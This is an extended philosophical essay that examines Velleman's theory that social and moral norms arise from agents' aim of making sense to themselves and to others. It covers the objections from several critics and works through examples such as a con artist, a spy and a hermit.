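# Deriving social norms from the aim of mutual intelligibility

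## Constitutive aims, intelligibility and social norms

Agents who deal with one another are mutually intelligible when each can make sense of what the others do. Some philosophers have tried to derive social norms, and even morality, from the need for mutual intelligibility. J. David Velleman tried this in two books. *How We Get Along* (2009) compares people in company with improvising actors who have to follow one another's performances. *Foundations for Moral Relativism* (2013, expanded edition 2015) uses similar ideas to defend the view that there are many moralities, each valid only among the people who live by it.

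Both books rest on a claim about individual actions, that to act at all is to aim at doing what makes sense. An action makes sense, or is intelligible, when one can see how it came out of the agent's beliefs, desires, emotions, habits and circumstances. People routinely explain each other's actions this way ("she left early because she was worried about the dog"), and philosophers call the practice folk psychology. Velleman holds that behaviour that doesn't aim at making sense is not action. This is much stronger than the claim, which most people would grant, that they usually prefer to make sense.

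### Constitutive aims

A constitutive aim of action is an aim that behaviour must have to count as action. Philosophers model this idea on belief, which they describe as aiming at truth. Someone who entertains a claim without regard for whether it is true is imagining or supposing it rather than believing it. Truth is therefore a standard for every belief.

Katsafanas (2018), in *Constitutivism about Practical Reasons*, defines a constitutive aim by two conditions. Each instance of a type of attitude or event must aim at the goal, and aiming at it must be part of what makes something an instance of that type. His example is chess. Someone who moves the pieces according to the rules but does not try to reach checkmate, or at least a draw, is not playing chess. Players have other aims as well, and a player may pass up a mate in two moves because she is enjoying the game. Katsafanas argues that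 a player who means to lose is playing a more complicated variant, in which a further aim overrides the aim of checkmate. A constitutivist about action will need a similar answer for the person who deliberately sets out to do something absurd.

An aim alone does not give anyone a reason, so Katsafanas adds a premise he calls Success: if an activity aims at a goal, the goal is a standard of success for the activity and generates reasons. A chess player has a reason to move the rook if doing so brings checkmate closer. But the player can quit the game, and then no longer has that reason. Constitutivism, the view that some norms bind every agent because they follow from what it is to act, depends on agents being unable to quit acting in the same way. In *Responses to Critics*, Velleman (2014) calls this the Kantian strategy, after Immanuel Kant's attempt to derive an objective norm from a standard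 that anyone deciding to act must be committed to.

If the strategy works, it yields norms that no agent can decline, without positing independent normative truths or making the norms depend on what each person happens to want. Katsafanas regards finding an aim that all actions share as the most challenging part of any constitutivist theory, since walking to the shop, robbing the shop and brushing one's teeth seem to have little in common. Christine Korsgaard, another prominent constitutivist, argues that an action must come from the agent as a unified whole, and that only Kant's categorical imperative fully unifies an agent. Morality would then be part of action from the start. Velleman begins with an aim that seems much less moral, that of understanding what one does.

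### From a sob to "a good cry"

*How We Get Along* opens with a person who is crying uncontrollably. At first, only hurt or grief causes his tears, and he may not even have noticed that he is crying. Then he gets hold of himself, realises what he is crying about, and settles down to have "a good cry" because crying strikes him as the thing that makes sense to do. He is as sad as before, but in Velleman's account his crying now depends on his understanding of it. If he had found nothing to cry about, he would have wondered why he was crying, and the tears would have tapered off.

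With that dependence, his crying gains the features that distinguish action from mere behaviour. He knows what he is doing, it is up to him whether to go on, and he now cries for a reason, whereas before something only caused him to cry. Velleman adds that the same drive explains how people can commit themselves to actions in advance.

In Velleman's theory, grief is the primary, or first-order, motive for crying. People do not cry in order to understand themselves. The drive toward self-understanding is a second-order motive, one concerned with how a person acts on other motives, and it can only reinforce or oppose the grief. Belief again offers a parallel. A rational agent does not try to perform as many intelligible actions as possible, just as a rational believer does not try to collect as many truths as possible. The agent does something only if it makes sense, and also needs some other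 motive for doing it.

A "method" actor works up real emotion and expresses it in ways that suit his character. An improviser does the same without a script, and has to stay in character or the scene stops making sense. Velleman's agent also improvises, but he plays himself, and the grief and the circumstances are real. In *Meaning*, the seventh chapter of *How We Get Along*, Velleman notes a limit to the comparison, which is that a performer on stage also wants the events to make a good story. The agent aims at intelligibility in the causal-psychological sense, which means acting in ways that one can understand as caused by his motives, habits and other characteristics.

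Katsafanas reconstructs an argument that every action has this aim, starting from an observation of Elizabeth Anscombe's. A person who does something intentionally knows what she is doing without having to observe herself. Someone walking to the office, for example, does not watch her feet to find out where she is going. Velleman explains this by a desire to know what one is doing. This desire leads people to form expectations about their next actions, and then inclines them to act as they expected. Someone who wants coffee understands herself when she walks to the kitchen and pours a cup. She would not understand herself if she poured the whole pot down the sink, so she is averse to doing it. She knows what she is doing because her expectation helped to bring it about. If all intentional action comes about this way, the desire to know what one is doing is part of what makes it action.

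This is an argument to the best explanation, so anyone with another explanation of Anscombe's observation can resist it. Knowing *what* one is doing is also different from understanding *why*. The woman at the sink knows that she is pouring coffee away, even if she doesn't understand why. The argument from Anscombe most directly supports an aim of knowing what one is doing, but the example of the good cry and everything Velleman later says about groups depend on an aim of understanding why.

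The philosopher Phil Clark raised a different doubt, about whether the aim is general enough to bind everyone. Someone searching for a particular thing aims to find it, but she need not have a general aim of finding whatever she looks for. Likewise, a cook making shrimp Alfredo may aim only to understand his own behaviour with respect to that dish. Each action would then have its own standard, and no norm would be common to them all. Velleman replies that a person who is still choosing what to do has no aim specific to any one option. He wants to do whichever makes more sense, and that aim covers all the options. This seems right as an account of choice, but it does not show that every possible agent, including an artificial one, must choose in this way.

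Velleman also appeals to social psychology experiments in which people led to assert something came to believe it, and people led to attribute an emotion to themselves acted it out. He takes such results as evidence of a strong and largely unconscious drive to keep conduct and self-conception consistent. In a review that shares the book's title, *How We Get Along*, Allan Hazlett (2009) objects that in biting into a bagel he wants the bagel and is not trying to make psychological sense. Velleman can reply that an unconscious drive need not show up as a thought about oneself. Still, the experiments show at most a common human tendency, which is weaker than a condition on acting at all.

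### Intelligible, predictable, justified, approved

A mild man is at a wedding when another guest jokes about his brother's stammer. He crosses the room and breaks the guest's jaw. His friends are astonished, because they could not have predicted the punch from what they knew about him. But it is intelligible. When they learn that the brother brought him up after their parents died, they can see how the joke, his loyalty and an afternoon of drinking led to the punch. His family approve of it, but approval is only an attitude that some people take. The punch is still unjustified, because a joke about a stammer is not a good enough reason to break someone's jaw.

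Velleman cannot separate intelligibility from justification quite so far, because he explains reasons in terms of intelligibility. Hussain (2004), in *The Guise of a Reason*, reads Velleman as holding that a consideration is a reason for an action if it can fit into an explanation of the action, and that the aim of self-knowledge reinforces those desires on which the agent could act with the best grasp of what he was doing. Hussain asks whether being aware that something explains an action is the same as being aware that it justifies the action. The two look different in the wedding case, where one can grant that the joke explains the punch very well and still wonder whether it counted in favour of punching anybody.

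Velleman's reply is that the standard is comparative. The agent aims at whatever makes *more* sense, and a man who has been gentle all his life might have understood himself better if he had taken his brother by the arm and left. So the punch may fail by the standard of intelligibility too. This reply is harder to give for Hazlett's example of a committed racist, to whom sharing a drinking fountain with people of the race she despises would make no sense. All her convictions and habits favor refusing, so that is what makes most sense for her. Hazlett leaves open whether this is a liability for the theory. The example does suggest that if intelligibility is to lead anywhere near morality, the argument will have to involve other people, not just the agent's aim of making sense to herself.

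### Habits, conventions, social norms and moral norms

Living with other people involves several kinds of norms. A woman who always puts on her left shoe first has a habit, which is not a norm. It does not depend on what others do, and she does nothing wrong if she starts with the right shoe tomorrow. Driving on the right is a convention, because people do it because others do, and driving on the left would have worked as well. Much of the theory of conventions treats them as solutions to coordination problems of this sort. Wearing dark clothes to a funeral is a social norm. Mourners expect it of one another and think less of someone who wears orange, although the colour is itself partly a convention and people elsewhere mourn in white. Returning the money in a lost wallet is a moral norm. It holds even when no one is looking, and it applies to finders who do not care what others think of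 them.

Velleman uses "mores" to mean the ways of thinking, feeling and acting on which the members of a community have converged. Besides rules of conduct, mores include what people joke about, what they take offence at and whom they admire. In the central chapter of his book on relativism, also online as LibreTexts' *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, he distinguishes behaviour that expresses an attitude from behaviour that follows a convention. When people have agreed to act in a certain way in certain circumstances, whatever they think or feel, observers can understand what they are doing from the circumstances alone. A handshake at the start of a meeting therefore reveals little about whether two people like each other, whereas anger at an insult reveals a good deal about a person's attitude, provided that people in that community ordinarily get angry at such insults.

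Velleman distinguishes mores from moralities. Mores cover trivial matters such as which fork to use or how long a skirt should be, and a person can be justified in defying them, whereas a morality makes "inexorable demands on unavoidable matters". He therefore has to explain how mores can acquire moral force and moral subject matter. He cannot appeal to a universal duty to obey local custom, because as a relativist he rejects universal duties. Nor can he appeal to the fear of sanctions or the wish to fit in, because morality also binds people who care about neither.

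### The argument for groups

His explanation extends the theory of the good cry to people who live together. Improvisers on a stage depend on one another, because what makes sense for each depends on what the rest are doing, and so a troupe works from scenarios that all its members know. Velleman thinks that a community's way of life consists of such scenarios. The argument has five steps:

1. Acting aims at making sense to oneself.
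2. Among others, this requires making sense to them.
3. Making sense to them requires shared ways of acting.
4. Those ways bind the people who share them.
5. Ways formed like this tend to be moral.

In *Acting*, the first chapter of *How We Get Along*, Velleman (2009) argues that rational agency tends to induce moral patterns in a way of life, through a gradual and contingent process of collective reasoning, but does not mandate them. He calls this kind of practical reasoning "pro-moral". Hazlett places the view between Kant, for whom immorality is irrational, and Bernard Williams, for whom practical reason leaves morality optional. Velleman's agents are under rational pressure to develop a moral way of life but may fail to do so.

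## Why making sense to oneself might require making sense to others

A person could, it seems, make sense to himself without making sense to anyone else. Walden's *Morality, Agency, and Other People* (2018) observes that self-intelligibility looks like something a person can achieve alone, so a theory that starts there needs a further argument to bring in other people. Velleman offers two. *How We Get Along* argues that people in company can understand their own conduct better when the others can understand it too. *Foundations for Moral Relativism* argues that people want to live with others, and that they can't do this unless others can understand them. The two arguments are easy to confuse because both end with people trying to make sense to one another.

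### The improvisation argument

Two flatmates have quarrelled, and the next morning one brings the other tea as a peace offering. If she sees what he is doing, she will either make peace or refuse to, and either way he will know whether the quarrel is over. But she may think he is pretending nothing happened and snap at him. He can't see why, and he no longer knows what it would make sense to do next, because he can't tell whether he is in the middle of an apology or a new quarrel.

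The argument from improvisation generalises from cases like this:

1. An agent aims to do what makes sense to him.
2. When he is dealing with someone else, what it makes sense for him to do depends on what she is doing.
3. What she does depends on how she understands him.
4. So he will find it easier to make sense to himself if she understands him.

The second premise comes from Velleman's comparison with a troupe of improvisers. On the third, Velleman (2009) writes in *Theory*, the sixth chapter of *How We Get Along*, that having understandable ways of replying to people can depend on understanding their replies, which can depend in turn on having made oneself understood to them. He is right to write "can" both times, since plenty of dealings go smoothly without much understanding. A man buying stamps does not need the clerk to know why he is writing letters. The conclusion, too, is only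 that it is easier to make sense to oneself among people who understand one. Nothing so far shows that it is impossible otherwise.

Velleman adds two claims that increase the advantage. One is that honest joint improvisation is simpler than deception and therefore, as Hazlett reports the argument, a more reliable way of becoming intelligible. Suppose the flatmate brings the tea to soften her up before he asks for a loan. He now has to keep up two stories, where an honest person has only one. Everything he says must fit both the friendly story she believes and the real one by which he understands himself. Each time she asks a question, he may have to add to the false story and then remember what he added.

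The other claim is that people can reuse shared scenarios, and that each one gives a person more things that it could make sense to do. When a colleague's father dies, a man who feels sorry for her but hardly knows her may not know what to do. If people in their community write letters of condolence, he can write one. He understands himself in doing so, and she knows what the letter is. Without the custom, a letter from a near-stranger about her father might puzzle them both. Velleman concludes that rational agency favours taking part in a shared way of life, because that way of life provides resources for self-understanding.

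Walden quotes a stronger statement from *How We Get Along*, that the aim of self-understanding "requires" interacting agents to join in an improvisational collaboration. But this requirement applies only to agents who are already interacting, and honesty and shared scenarios are included only as aids to the collaboration.

Schapiro (2014), in *Velleman on the Work of Human Agency*, questions the theatre comparison. She doubts that audiences go to plays mainly to understand the characters. Bad acting bores and disappoints her but doesn't puzzle her, because she can explain what the struggling actor is doing. Velleman grants that audiences have other interests, but replies that they can't believe in characters whose behaviour they can't understand. He adds that improvisers run a greater risk of incoherence than actors with a script, because they are responsible for what they say as well as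 how they say it. The argument about groups relies little on the comparison with the theatre. It requires that people depend on one another's understanding, as the flatmates do.

### The sociality argument

The argument in *Foundations for Moral Relativism* starts from a motive:

1. Human beings need, and have a drive, to live with other people in personal interaction and not merely near them.
2. Personal interaction requires each party to interpret the other and to be interpretable in turn.
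3. People can always break off dealings with someone they cannot interpret.
4. So the drive to live with others brings with it a drive toward mutual interpretability.

Velleman calls the motive a drive rather than a desire because it is inchoate and can be specified in several ways. It may be a drive to connect with others, to function as a person among persons, or to be a person, insofar as being a person is a social status. He calls this part of his theory "speculative sociology" and derives from it the norms of charity and generosity, which govern interpreters and the people they interpret.

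Velleman supports the third premise by comparing social interaction to the Turing Test. In the test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a human being or a machine. Velleman thinks that anyone who deals with other people is in the computer's position. Just as the computer fails if the judge writes it off as a machine, a person fails if others write him off as mentally ill or deficient, or as "just too weird to bother with". Whatever else is at stake in an interaction, so is his standing as someone to deal with at all.

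Imagine that a woman at a bus stop asks a stranger whether the number 12 has gone, and he earnestly tells her that Thursday is heavier than it looks. She will probably smile, move along the bench and stop talking to him. She can do this without thinking that he is wicked or even wrong.

Velleman allows exceptions. A man can care passionately about bottle caps, because he can pursue the hobby at home or among other collectors, where nobody else has to interpret him immediately. He can also lie now and then, or keep a secret. But Velleman holds that such exceptions must be rare, or the person will fail this social Turing Test and become "a non-person".

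In *Sociality and solitude*, Velleman (2013) connects the Turing test with self-understanding. He reports that computer scientists following Turing discovered that a program could pass for a person only if it presented a coherent persona, and that it therefore needed a representation of the person it was simulating. Velleman's preferred explanation of how people present a coherent persona is that they too act on a conception of who they are, even though they already are the people they present. He imagines a parrot that can answer an examiner's follow-up questions. It still couldn't respond properly to "Speak up, please" unless it could think of itself as the speaker the examiner wanted to hear better. If Velleman is right, people use the same ability to understand themselves and to make themselves intelligible to others. That would explain why the two so often go together, but it wouldn't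 follow that anyone with the ability must use it for both.

### How the arguments differ in strength

In his review of *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, Antti Kauppinen (2015) notes that Velleman elsewhere makes interpretability the aim that distinguishes action from mere behaviour, so that the force of a community's mores would come from the nature of action itself. In *Foundations* it comes instead from a motive for sociality, which Kauppinen calls deep-rooted but "presumably contingent", meaning that human beings might not have had it. An intelligent species descended from solitary animals might lack this motive, and whether artificial agents have it is a further question. An agent without it could ignore the sociality argument and make no mistake in reasoning.

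The improvisation argument is therefore stronger in that its first premise, if true, is true of everything that acts. But it gives those agents a rather indirect interest in other people, whose understanding matters because it helps agents understand themselves. Creatures with a drive to live with others have a direct interest in being understood by them, even when they already understand themselves. The man at the bus stop may have a private theory of weekdays that makes his remark clear to him. On the improvisation argument, he loses little until somebody's reply baffles him, but if he has that drive, he has already lost something because the woman has moved away.

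A later step in the improvisation argument also depends on contingent facts. Walden objects that human psychology and culture determine how strongly the aim of self-understanding pushes people toward open and reciprocal dealings, and that both could have evolved differently. So even if the aim belongs to action as such, it may lead to such dealings only because of how humans happen to have developed.

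### A con artist, a spy and a hermit

A con artist persuades a widow that he is an investment adviser. He studies her closely while carefully hiding his own intentions. All the premises about interdependence are true of him, since his next move depends on hers and hers depends on how she understands him. He needs to know how she understands him, and he knows this better than most honest people would because he designed her mistake. But he doesn't need her to understand him correctly.

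This exposes a gap in the improvisation argument. The flatmate got into difficulty because he didn't know how his gesture had come across. If he had known that she took the tea for a pretence, her snapping at him would have made sense to him, and he could have chosen his next step accordingly. To follow his own part, an agent needs to keep track of how others see him. Making himself understood is usually the easiest way to do that, but not the only way.

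Velleman can still appeal to simplicity. Two stories are harder to keep up than one, and the con artist may become so muddled that he no longer knows what he is doing. That risk is real, but its size depends on his talent, and he can weigh the money against it. He also isn't inauthentic in Velleman's sense. As Hazlett explains, Velleman's inauthentic person acts on a false conception of what he is doing, whereas the con artist deceives the widow but keeps a clear view of himself.

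He does well by the sociality argument too, since the widow finds him delightful company. Velleman groups deception with inscrutability because both prevent others from interpreting one correctly, and he warns that either can lead to failing the social Turing Test. But a computer passes Turing's test because the judge misreads it. People fail the social test by being unreadable, and a skilful liar is very readable. Velleman's account of reasons for acting even allows for such deception. He says that an agent should preferably fit his behaviour to the attitudes that others can most readily interpret him as having, and adds in a note that the agent may not actually have them.

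A spy under deep cover is harder to set aside as an occasional exception. He lies to his neighbours for twenty years, and none of them doubts that he is a person worth dealing with. Whether he satisfies his drive toward sociality depends on how one describes it. He satisfies a drive to function as a person among persons every day, but perhaps not a drive toward connection, because his neighbours are fond of someone who does not exist, and many people in his position would be lonely. So the sociality argument gives him a reason for candour only if he wants connection, and even then one handler who knows the truth might be enough for him.

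Neither argument applies well to a hermit. He has no replies to understand, and gathering firewood makes sense to him without an audience. If he has the drive toward sociality, it gives him some reason to return to town, but he may have better reasons to stay where he is. Velleman's paper on solitude suggests a link between the hermit and other people. Following Hannah Arendt, he describes solitude as keeping oneself company, and he takes from the psychoanalyst Donald Winnicott the idea that children learn to be alone in the presence of others. A child lies in bed, aware that his parents are talking downstairs and that they are aware of him. He comes to notice that he is someone, and that he can be there for himself. This may well be how people acquire the capacity for solitude, but it would not show that a hermit has to keep making sense to others, just as someone who learned to read from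 a teacher doesn't need the teacher present to read.

Walden uses another argument to try to show that even a hermit must be interpretable. An agent must have beliefs, desires and intentions about particular things in the world. Walden asks what makes a man's intention to blow up Windsor Castle an intention about that building, when a bad guidebook might have led him to make all his plans for Buckingham Palace. He answers that publicly available facts must settle this, such as where the man goes and what he does there, and that they do so only as part of an interpretation of him. If Walden is right, even Robinson Crusoe must be interpretable to be an agent.

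But Walden's interpreter knows everything that anyone could learn by observing the agent. Spies and con artists are as intelligible to such an interpreter as anyone else, and Walden intends this because he wants his condition to allow for people who mislead others. To derive a duty of respect, he needs further premises about what reflective agents owe their interpreters. Unlike the drive toward sociality, the condition covers all agents, but an agent can meet it without making himself understood by the people he lives with.

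### A community of one

Velleman discusses liars and people who keep secrets. He writes that some people have strong motives for being uninterpretable to their community in some respect, and that these motives give them reason to be so. If they ignored the motives, they would become uninterpretable to "the minimal community consisting of" themselves.

Suppose a woman is hiding a refugee in her attic when the police call. She cares about the man and despises the people looking for him. If she told them the truth, they might understand her very well, but she wouldn't understand herself. Lying is what makes sense coming from her, so she has reason to lie. Kauppinen explains the reply similarly, saying that a person who could make no sense of himself if he did what everyone expected might have stronger reason to do something they couldn't understand.

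Velleman needs some such reply, because a theory that implied this woman was irrational would be a bad theory. But the reply applies equally well to the con artist. He too has reason to stay opaque, since he wants the money, has no qualms, and would be at a loss to explain it if he suddenly confessed to the widow.

The reply also weakens the sociality argument. Velleman defines a person's community, for these purposes, as the people with whom he needs to interact and who must therefore recognise him as someone to interact with. A person doesn't have to win that recognition from himself and cannot get away from himself. The account of solitude gives the phrase "minimal community" some content, since a person can be company for himself. Still, a community of one lacks the feature the third premise relied on, that others may refuse to deal with you.

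A more serious difficulty concerns the source of reasons' force. *Foundations* traces it to the drive toward mutual interpretability, which arises from the drive to live with others. But when being interpretable to others conflicts with making sense to oneself, Velleman gives priority to self-understanding, and it is hard to see how a drive to live with others could explain that. In a note to the passage, he refers readers to his earlier books, including *How We Get Along*, for the theory of agency behind it. So in such conflicts the sociality argument depends on the aim of self-understanding, as the improvisation argument does, and the only link between that aim and other people is the claim that their understanding usually helps one achieve it.

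Step 2 then holds as a general rule, except for people with a strong enough motive for concealment and enough skill to succeed at it. This may be all Velleman needs to explain how communities form, because most people usually have no reason to hide what they are doing, and a shared way of life can survive a few liars. But a rule with these exceptions isn't enough to show a con artist that he is going wrong as an agent.

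### Whether people aim at making sense at all

If the agent's understanding of himself is ultimately decisive, it matters a good deal whether he really aims at it. Hazlett's example of the bagel, which he eats simply because he wants it, challenges the idea that agents have this aim. Hazlett calls the supposed extra motive "one thought too many", Bernard Williams's phrase, and thinks Velleman has described a familiar kind of inauthenticity. People ordinarily call someone inauthentic when he can't simply do what he wants and always has to consider what a person like him would do in the circumstances.

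Velleman also appeals to a largely unconscious drive in replying to Schapiro, who had said that the theatrical comparison can make agents look self-absorbed. He tells her that practical reasoning is only the conscious tip of the iceberg. In *Sociality and solitude* he distinguishes being aware of oneself from attending to oneself. He rarely wears a suit, and when he crosses the street in one, he squares his shoulders, walks a bit slower and pulls in his gut without thinking about the suit. When he forgets the suit altogether, he plops down on the damp grass. Until then, a conception of himself was guiding him, although he paid it no attention. The man with the bagel might likewise understand himself as eating his lunch without attending to that understanding.

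The suit is a convincing example, but it involves a man presenting himself as well dressed in the street, and Hazlett already accepts that much of what people do, especially their social behaviour, may be a kind of performance. His doubt is about things like eating, where hunger seems to explain everything. Answering it would require a case in which someone is still hungry but no longer understands what he is doing. Someone who has just decided that he is full, and then notices that he is halfway through another bagel, may stop and wonder what he is doing. But he may also go on eating, and it is not obvious that he is then no longer acting, as Velleman would have to say.

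Hazlett allows that his objection may be irrelevant, because intelligibility could be a standard of correctness for actions whether or not anyone cares about it. But Velleman derives the standard from the aim, so he can't easily give up the aim and keep the standard. The bagel example is less damaging to Velleman's account of groups, given what Hazlett concedes about social behaviour. If some actions lack the aim, though, the improvisation argument loses its advantage over the sociality argument, which was that its starting point held for every agent.

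Clea Rees (2014), in *Are intelligible agents square?*, goes further than Hazlett. The first thesis that she finds in *How We Get Along* is that making sense of oneself *to oneself and others* is a constitutive aim of action. She argues against it that an agent may deliberately act in ways that fit neither her own conception of herself nor other people's conceptions of her. (Rees has a separate objection, about vice, to the claim that this aim grounds norms.)

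One might imagine an accountant who is known for her caution and rather proud of it. One lunchtime she climbs into the town fountain in her work clothes. She does it deliberately, taking off her watch first, and she knows that neither she nor her colleagues will be able to reconcile it with anything they believe about her.

Velleman could say that she must have had a motive, perhaps that she was sick of being careful, and that this motive makes sense of the act. Often this will be true. But if any motive is enough, then nobody who acts on a motive can fail to make sense, and intelligibility can't guide a choice. He could say instead that she wasn't acting, but that is hard to believe when she remembered her watch. A more promising answer is that she did aim to make sense but wanted something else more, like Katsafanas's chess player who passes up a quick mate because she is enjoying the game.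 We would then expect the frustrated aim to have some effect, perhaps discomfort or an urge to explain herself when she got back to the office. Many people would feel that urge. But if Rees is right, someone could climb in without it and still be acting, in which case most agents want to make sense but agency doesn't require it.

The words "and others" in the thesis are even harder to defend. The accountant baffles her colleagues, but she at least lets them see what she is really doing. The con artist plans every word he says to the widow, and he does not want her to understand him.

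## How the need to be interpreted leads to shared ways of acting

The con artist who poses as an investment adviser depends on shared ways of acting as much as any honest person does. He carries a leather folder and declines to discuss his other clients because people in the widow's community expect this of advisers. If advisers had no common way of behaving, he would have nothing to imitate. So step 3 of Velleman's argument, that making sense to others requires shared ways of acting, may hold even for people who escape step 2. Velleman similarly notes that a person who acts unintelligibly to seem dangerous still has to know how others will try to interpret him, so that he can make sure they fail.

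### Charity and generosity

Velleman's explanation of shared ways of acting begins with how quickly people have to understand one another. Suppose a woman steps into a lift and tells a colleague that she could murder Martin in accounts. The colleague has about a second to laugh, sympathise or become alarmed. The woman's words and behaviour alone don't determine what she means, because what people do depends on both their beliefs and their desires. A man who opens an umbrella may expect rain and want to stay dry, or he may believe that umbrellas cause rain and want to get wet. An interpreter can keep almost any guess about what he wants by changing her guess about what he believes.

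Donald Davidson argued that interpreters must narrow the possibilities by charity, which means assuming that other people mostly believe what is true and want what is good by the interpreters' own standards. He thought that even an interpreter with unlimited time and evidence would have to do this. In *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, Velleman claims only that people have to do it in practice, because they interpret each other in real time. He compares them to a computer with a library of sub-routines, in which the most readily available are the interpreter's own beliefs and desires. The colleague in the lift, for example, laughs because he would have been joking if he had made the remark himself.

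The woman can foresee this. If she wants him to understand her, it helps to be the sort of person he takes her for, someone who says such things as a joke. Velleman uses the word "generosity" for thinking and acting in ways that make other people's charitable assumptions about oneself true. The colleague has the same reason to live up to her assumptions about him. Each of them bases those assumptions on his or her own attitudes, so they will tend to converge on what to believe and what to want. Velleman does not expect them to become identical. People who share many attitudes can still have eccentricities, but these have to be of a recognisable kind. He says an odd sense of humour is fine, but someone who laughs at manhole covers has no sense of humour at all.

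The facts give people an obvious basis for converging on beliefs. Converging on feelings is harder, because human nature leaves a good deal open. Velleman's first example is seriousness. Suppose a man tells a meeting he will resign if the firm moves to the ring road. Adding "I'm serious" won't help unless the others can tell that he is serious when he says *that*. Everyone in the office has to take seriousness for granted on some subjects and joking for granted on others. If resignation is a serious subject and the canteen is a joke, he had better not joke about resigning or speak solemnly about the canteen if he wants to be understood.

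Anger works the same way. People need to be able to tell whether someone is angry without asking him, since asking could be risky if he is. So it helps if a community has recognised offences and its members feel offended by those and little else. If a man flies into a rage when people hold doors open for him, they have to guess what they did to offend him. Over time, they may also fail to notice when he is angry for an ordinary reason.

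On Sarkissian's (2022) reading in *Well functioning daos and moral relativism*, Velleman claims that people come to adopt the same values, because holding shared values is itself a fundamental way of being interpretable. Sarkissian stresses that this goes beyond adopting a common code for showing attitudes people already had.

It isn't clear that interpretation requires so much agreement. A woman may know that her husband goes quiet when he is furious and jokes at funerals because he is upset, and so understand him instantly, although she shouts when angry and cries at funerals. A nurse on a children's ward can understand two-year-olds without wanting what they want. Quick interpretation depends on the right expectations. Similarity makes these easy to form, especially among people who meet briefly and know little about each other, but people can also form them through acquaintance. The need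 to be interpreted therefore pushes people toward a common range of recognisable characters and reactions, more strongly among near-strangers than at home. Velleman allows for this by letting people differ within a limited set of alternatives.

*A World unto Itself* (2019) models communication formally using active inference, a theory on which organisms perceive and act so as to reduce the mismatch between what they expect and what they observe. In the model, people have a built-in expectation that their mental states align with those of other people, and cooperative communication is a search for evidence of that alignment. In Velleman's terms, a person with this expectation could respond to a mismatch charitably, by looking for a reading on which the other person agrees with her after all, or generously, by changing herself. Convergence is easy to derive from this model, but only because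 the model already assumes that people expect alignment. Velleman wants to explain why people would seek alignment at all.

### Being ordinary

The sociologist Harvey Sacks thought that people work at being ordinary, whatever else they are doing. On a dull evening, he observed, most people turn on the television rather than study the wall, because they know that watching television is how one spends a usual evening. He applied the same idea to love affairs, drugs and crimes, which people report as having gone in the usual way. In his essay "Doables", Velleman adds that someone who gives up an evening of television to rob an all-night grocery will still rob it in the ordinary way, having seen it done on television.

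If everyone tries to do what is ordinary, and what is ordinary is whatever everyone does, nobody can know in advance what to do. Velleman calls this a classic coordination problem, in which what each person should do depends on what the others do, and several solutions would work. Since people mostly coordinate with those around them, what is ordinary in Omaha differs from what is ordinary in Ramallah.

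The bored person at home is a slightly awkward example for Velleman, because nobody is there to interpret him. Velleman takes from the philosopher Alfred Schutz the idea that people use their group's standard types of action to understand others and be understood, and he admits in a note that this doesn't cover solitary actions. He suggests that people choose recognised ways of being bored so that they can interpret themselves. That explanation relies on the aim of self-understanding from *How We Get Along*, since a drive to live with others would hardly account for what people do alone. Habit might explain the behaviour just as well, since a man who has often stared into the fridge when bored may do it again without understanding himself any better.

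### Doables

If three men seize a fourth in the street, drive him to a building and lock him in a room, they may have arrested him, provided their country has police, warrants and charges. In a place where nobody has heard of such a procedure, they can overpower him and hold him, but they can't set out to *arrest* him. They have no concept of an arrest, and neither does he, so he couldn't recognise what they are doing as one. Velleman uses the word "doable" for a type of action that a community recognises and that its members can therefore set out to perform. His own examples include filibustering and excommunicating.

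Velleman contrasts doables, or things to do, with things that people observe. Birds exist before anyone classifies them, so some classifications may fit them better than others. An agent, however, makes an action by enacting a description of it, and he gets most of his descriptions from the people around him. Individuals do invent new things to do, but nobody could invent a whole repertoire from scratch. Velleman cites the sociologist Ann Swidler, who describes culture as a toolkit from which people assemble their conduct.

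Even a handshake can differ in this way. Velleman borrows an example from the anthropologist Edwin Ardener, who compared English speakers with the Ibo of south-eastern Nigeria. In English, the hand stops at the wrist, but *aka*, the Ibo word usually translated as "hand", covers the arm to just below the shoulder. English speakers regard shaking hands and gripping someone's arm as two different greetings. The Ibo regard them as cooler and warmer versions of the same greeting, so a stiff English handshake may feel to an Ibo speaker like being offered two fingers. Both groups can make both movements, but they differ over what someone is doing when he makes them.

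The anthropologist Michelle Rosaldo found a larger difference among the Ilongot of the Philippines, who had nothing that quite amounted to a promise, so someone who had grown up among them could not have made one. The nearest thing was an oath calling down some calamity on the speaker if he failed to do what he had said. When friends who had arranged to work with Rosaldo didn't turn up, she was outraged. They worried about her anger, which was dangerous, and looked for gifts that might calm her down, but they didn't apologise for breaking a commitment.

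Many doables are long sequences with parts for several people. Velleman uses an example from Roger Schank and Robert Abelson, who argued that a robot would need to know many such scenarios to simulate an intelligent agent. To get a meal in a restaurant, a customer has to wait for a table or find one, read the menu, and order the main course but leave dessert for later, while the staff do their parts. Someone who mistakes a private dinner party for a restaurant will realize something is wrong when the host comes over to shake his hand. Even a mugger needs a scenario, because his victim has to know that this is a mugging in order to play his part and hand over his wallet.

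The participants must also know that they share the scenario. Velleman uses Margaret Gilbert's account of joint intentions to argue that pedestrians on a crowded pavement act together in leaving each other alone. Each intends to keep to himself provided the others intend the same, and shows it by not staring or following too closely. They therefore need common knowledge of what counts as staring or following too closely, which means that everyone must know it, know that everyone else knows it, and so on.

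Velleman thinks that communities construct their set of possible actions, or "doables", in the course of deciding what is ordinary, rather than choosing from a list that is the same for everybody. This is also why he doubts that communities with very different doables can really disagree about what to do. The claim that actions are constructed is convincing for arrests and promises, but less so for handing someone a fish, which two castaways without a common language could probably manage. Velleman concedes in a note that some categories of action, such as moving from place to place, are universal, though only in the sense that every community has actions that fall under them. A community might have words for walking, swimming and climbing without having a concept of locomotion. The castaway example suggests that some particular actions, as well as broad categories, may need very little construction.

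### Doing a thing well

Two lectures that Velleman added to the 2015 edition of *Foundations* connect acting with shared standards in another way. In *Morality Here and There*, Velleman takes from Aristotle the idea that an action is behaviour with both a specific aim, such as loosening phlegm, and the aim of doing the thing well. Someone who politely clears his throat has this second aim, but someone who coughs helplessly does not.

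Velleman says that a father who plays a weak shot so that his daughter can win at tennis isn't really playing tennis, because he isn't trying to play it well. He is entertaining her by pretending to play, and he tries to do that well, since it would spoil things if she noticed. On this view, what a person is doing depends on what he is trying to do well, so acting involves trying to give a good example of some type of action, even when someone loses a game on purpose.

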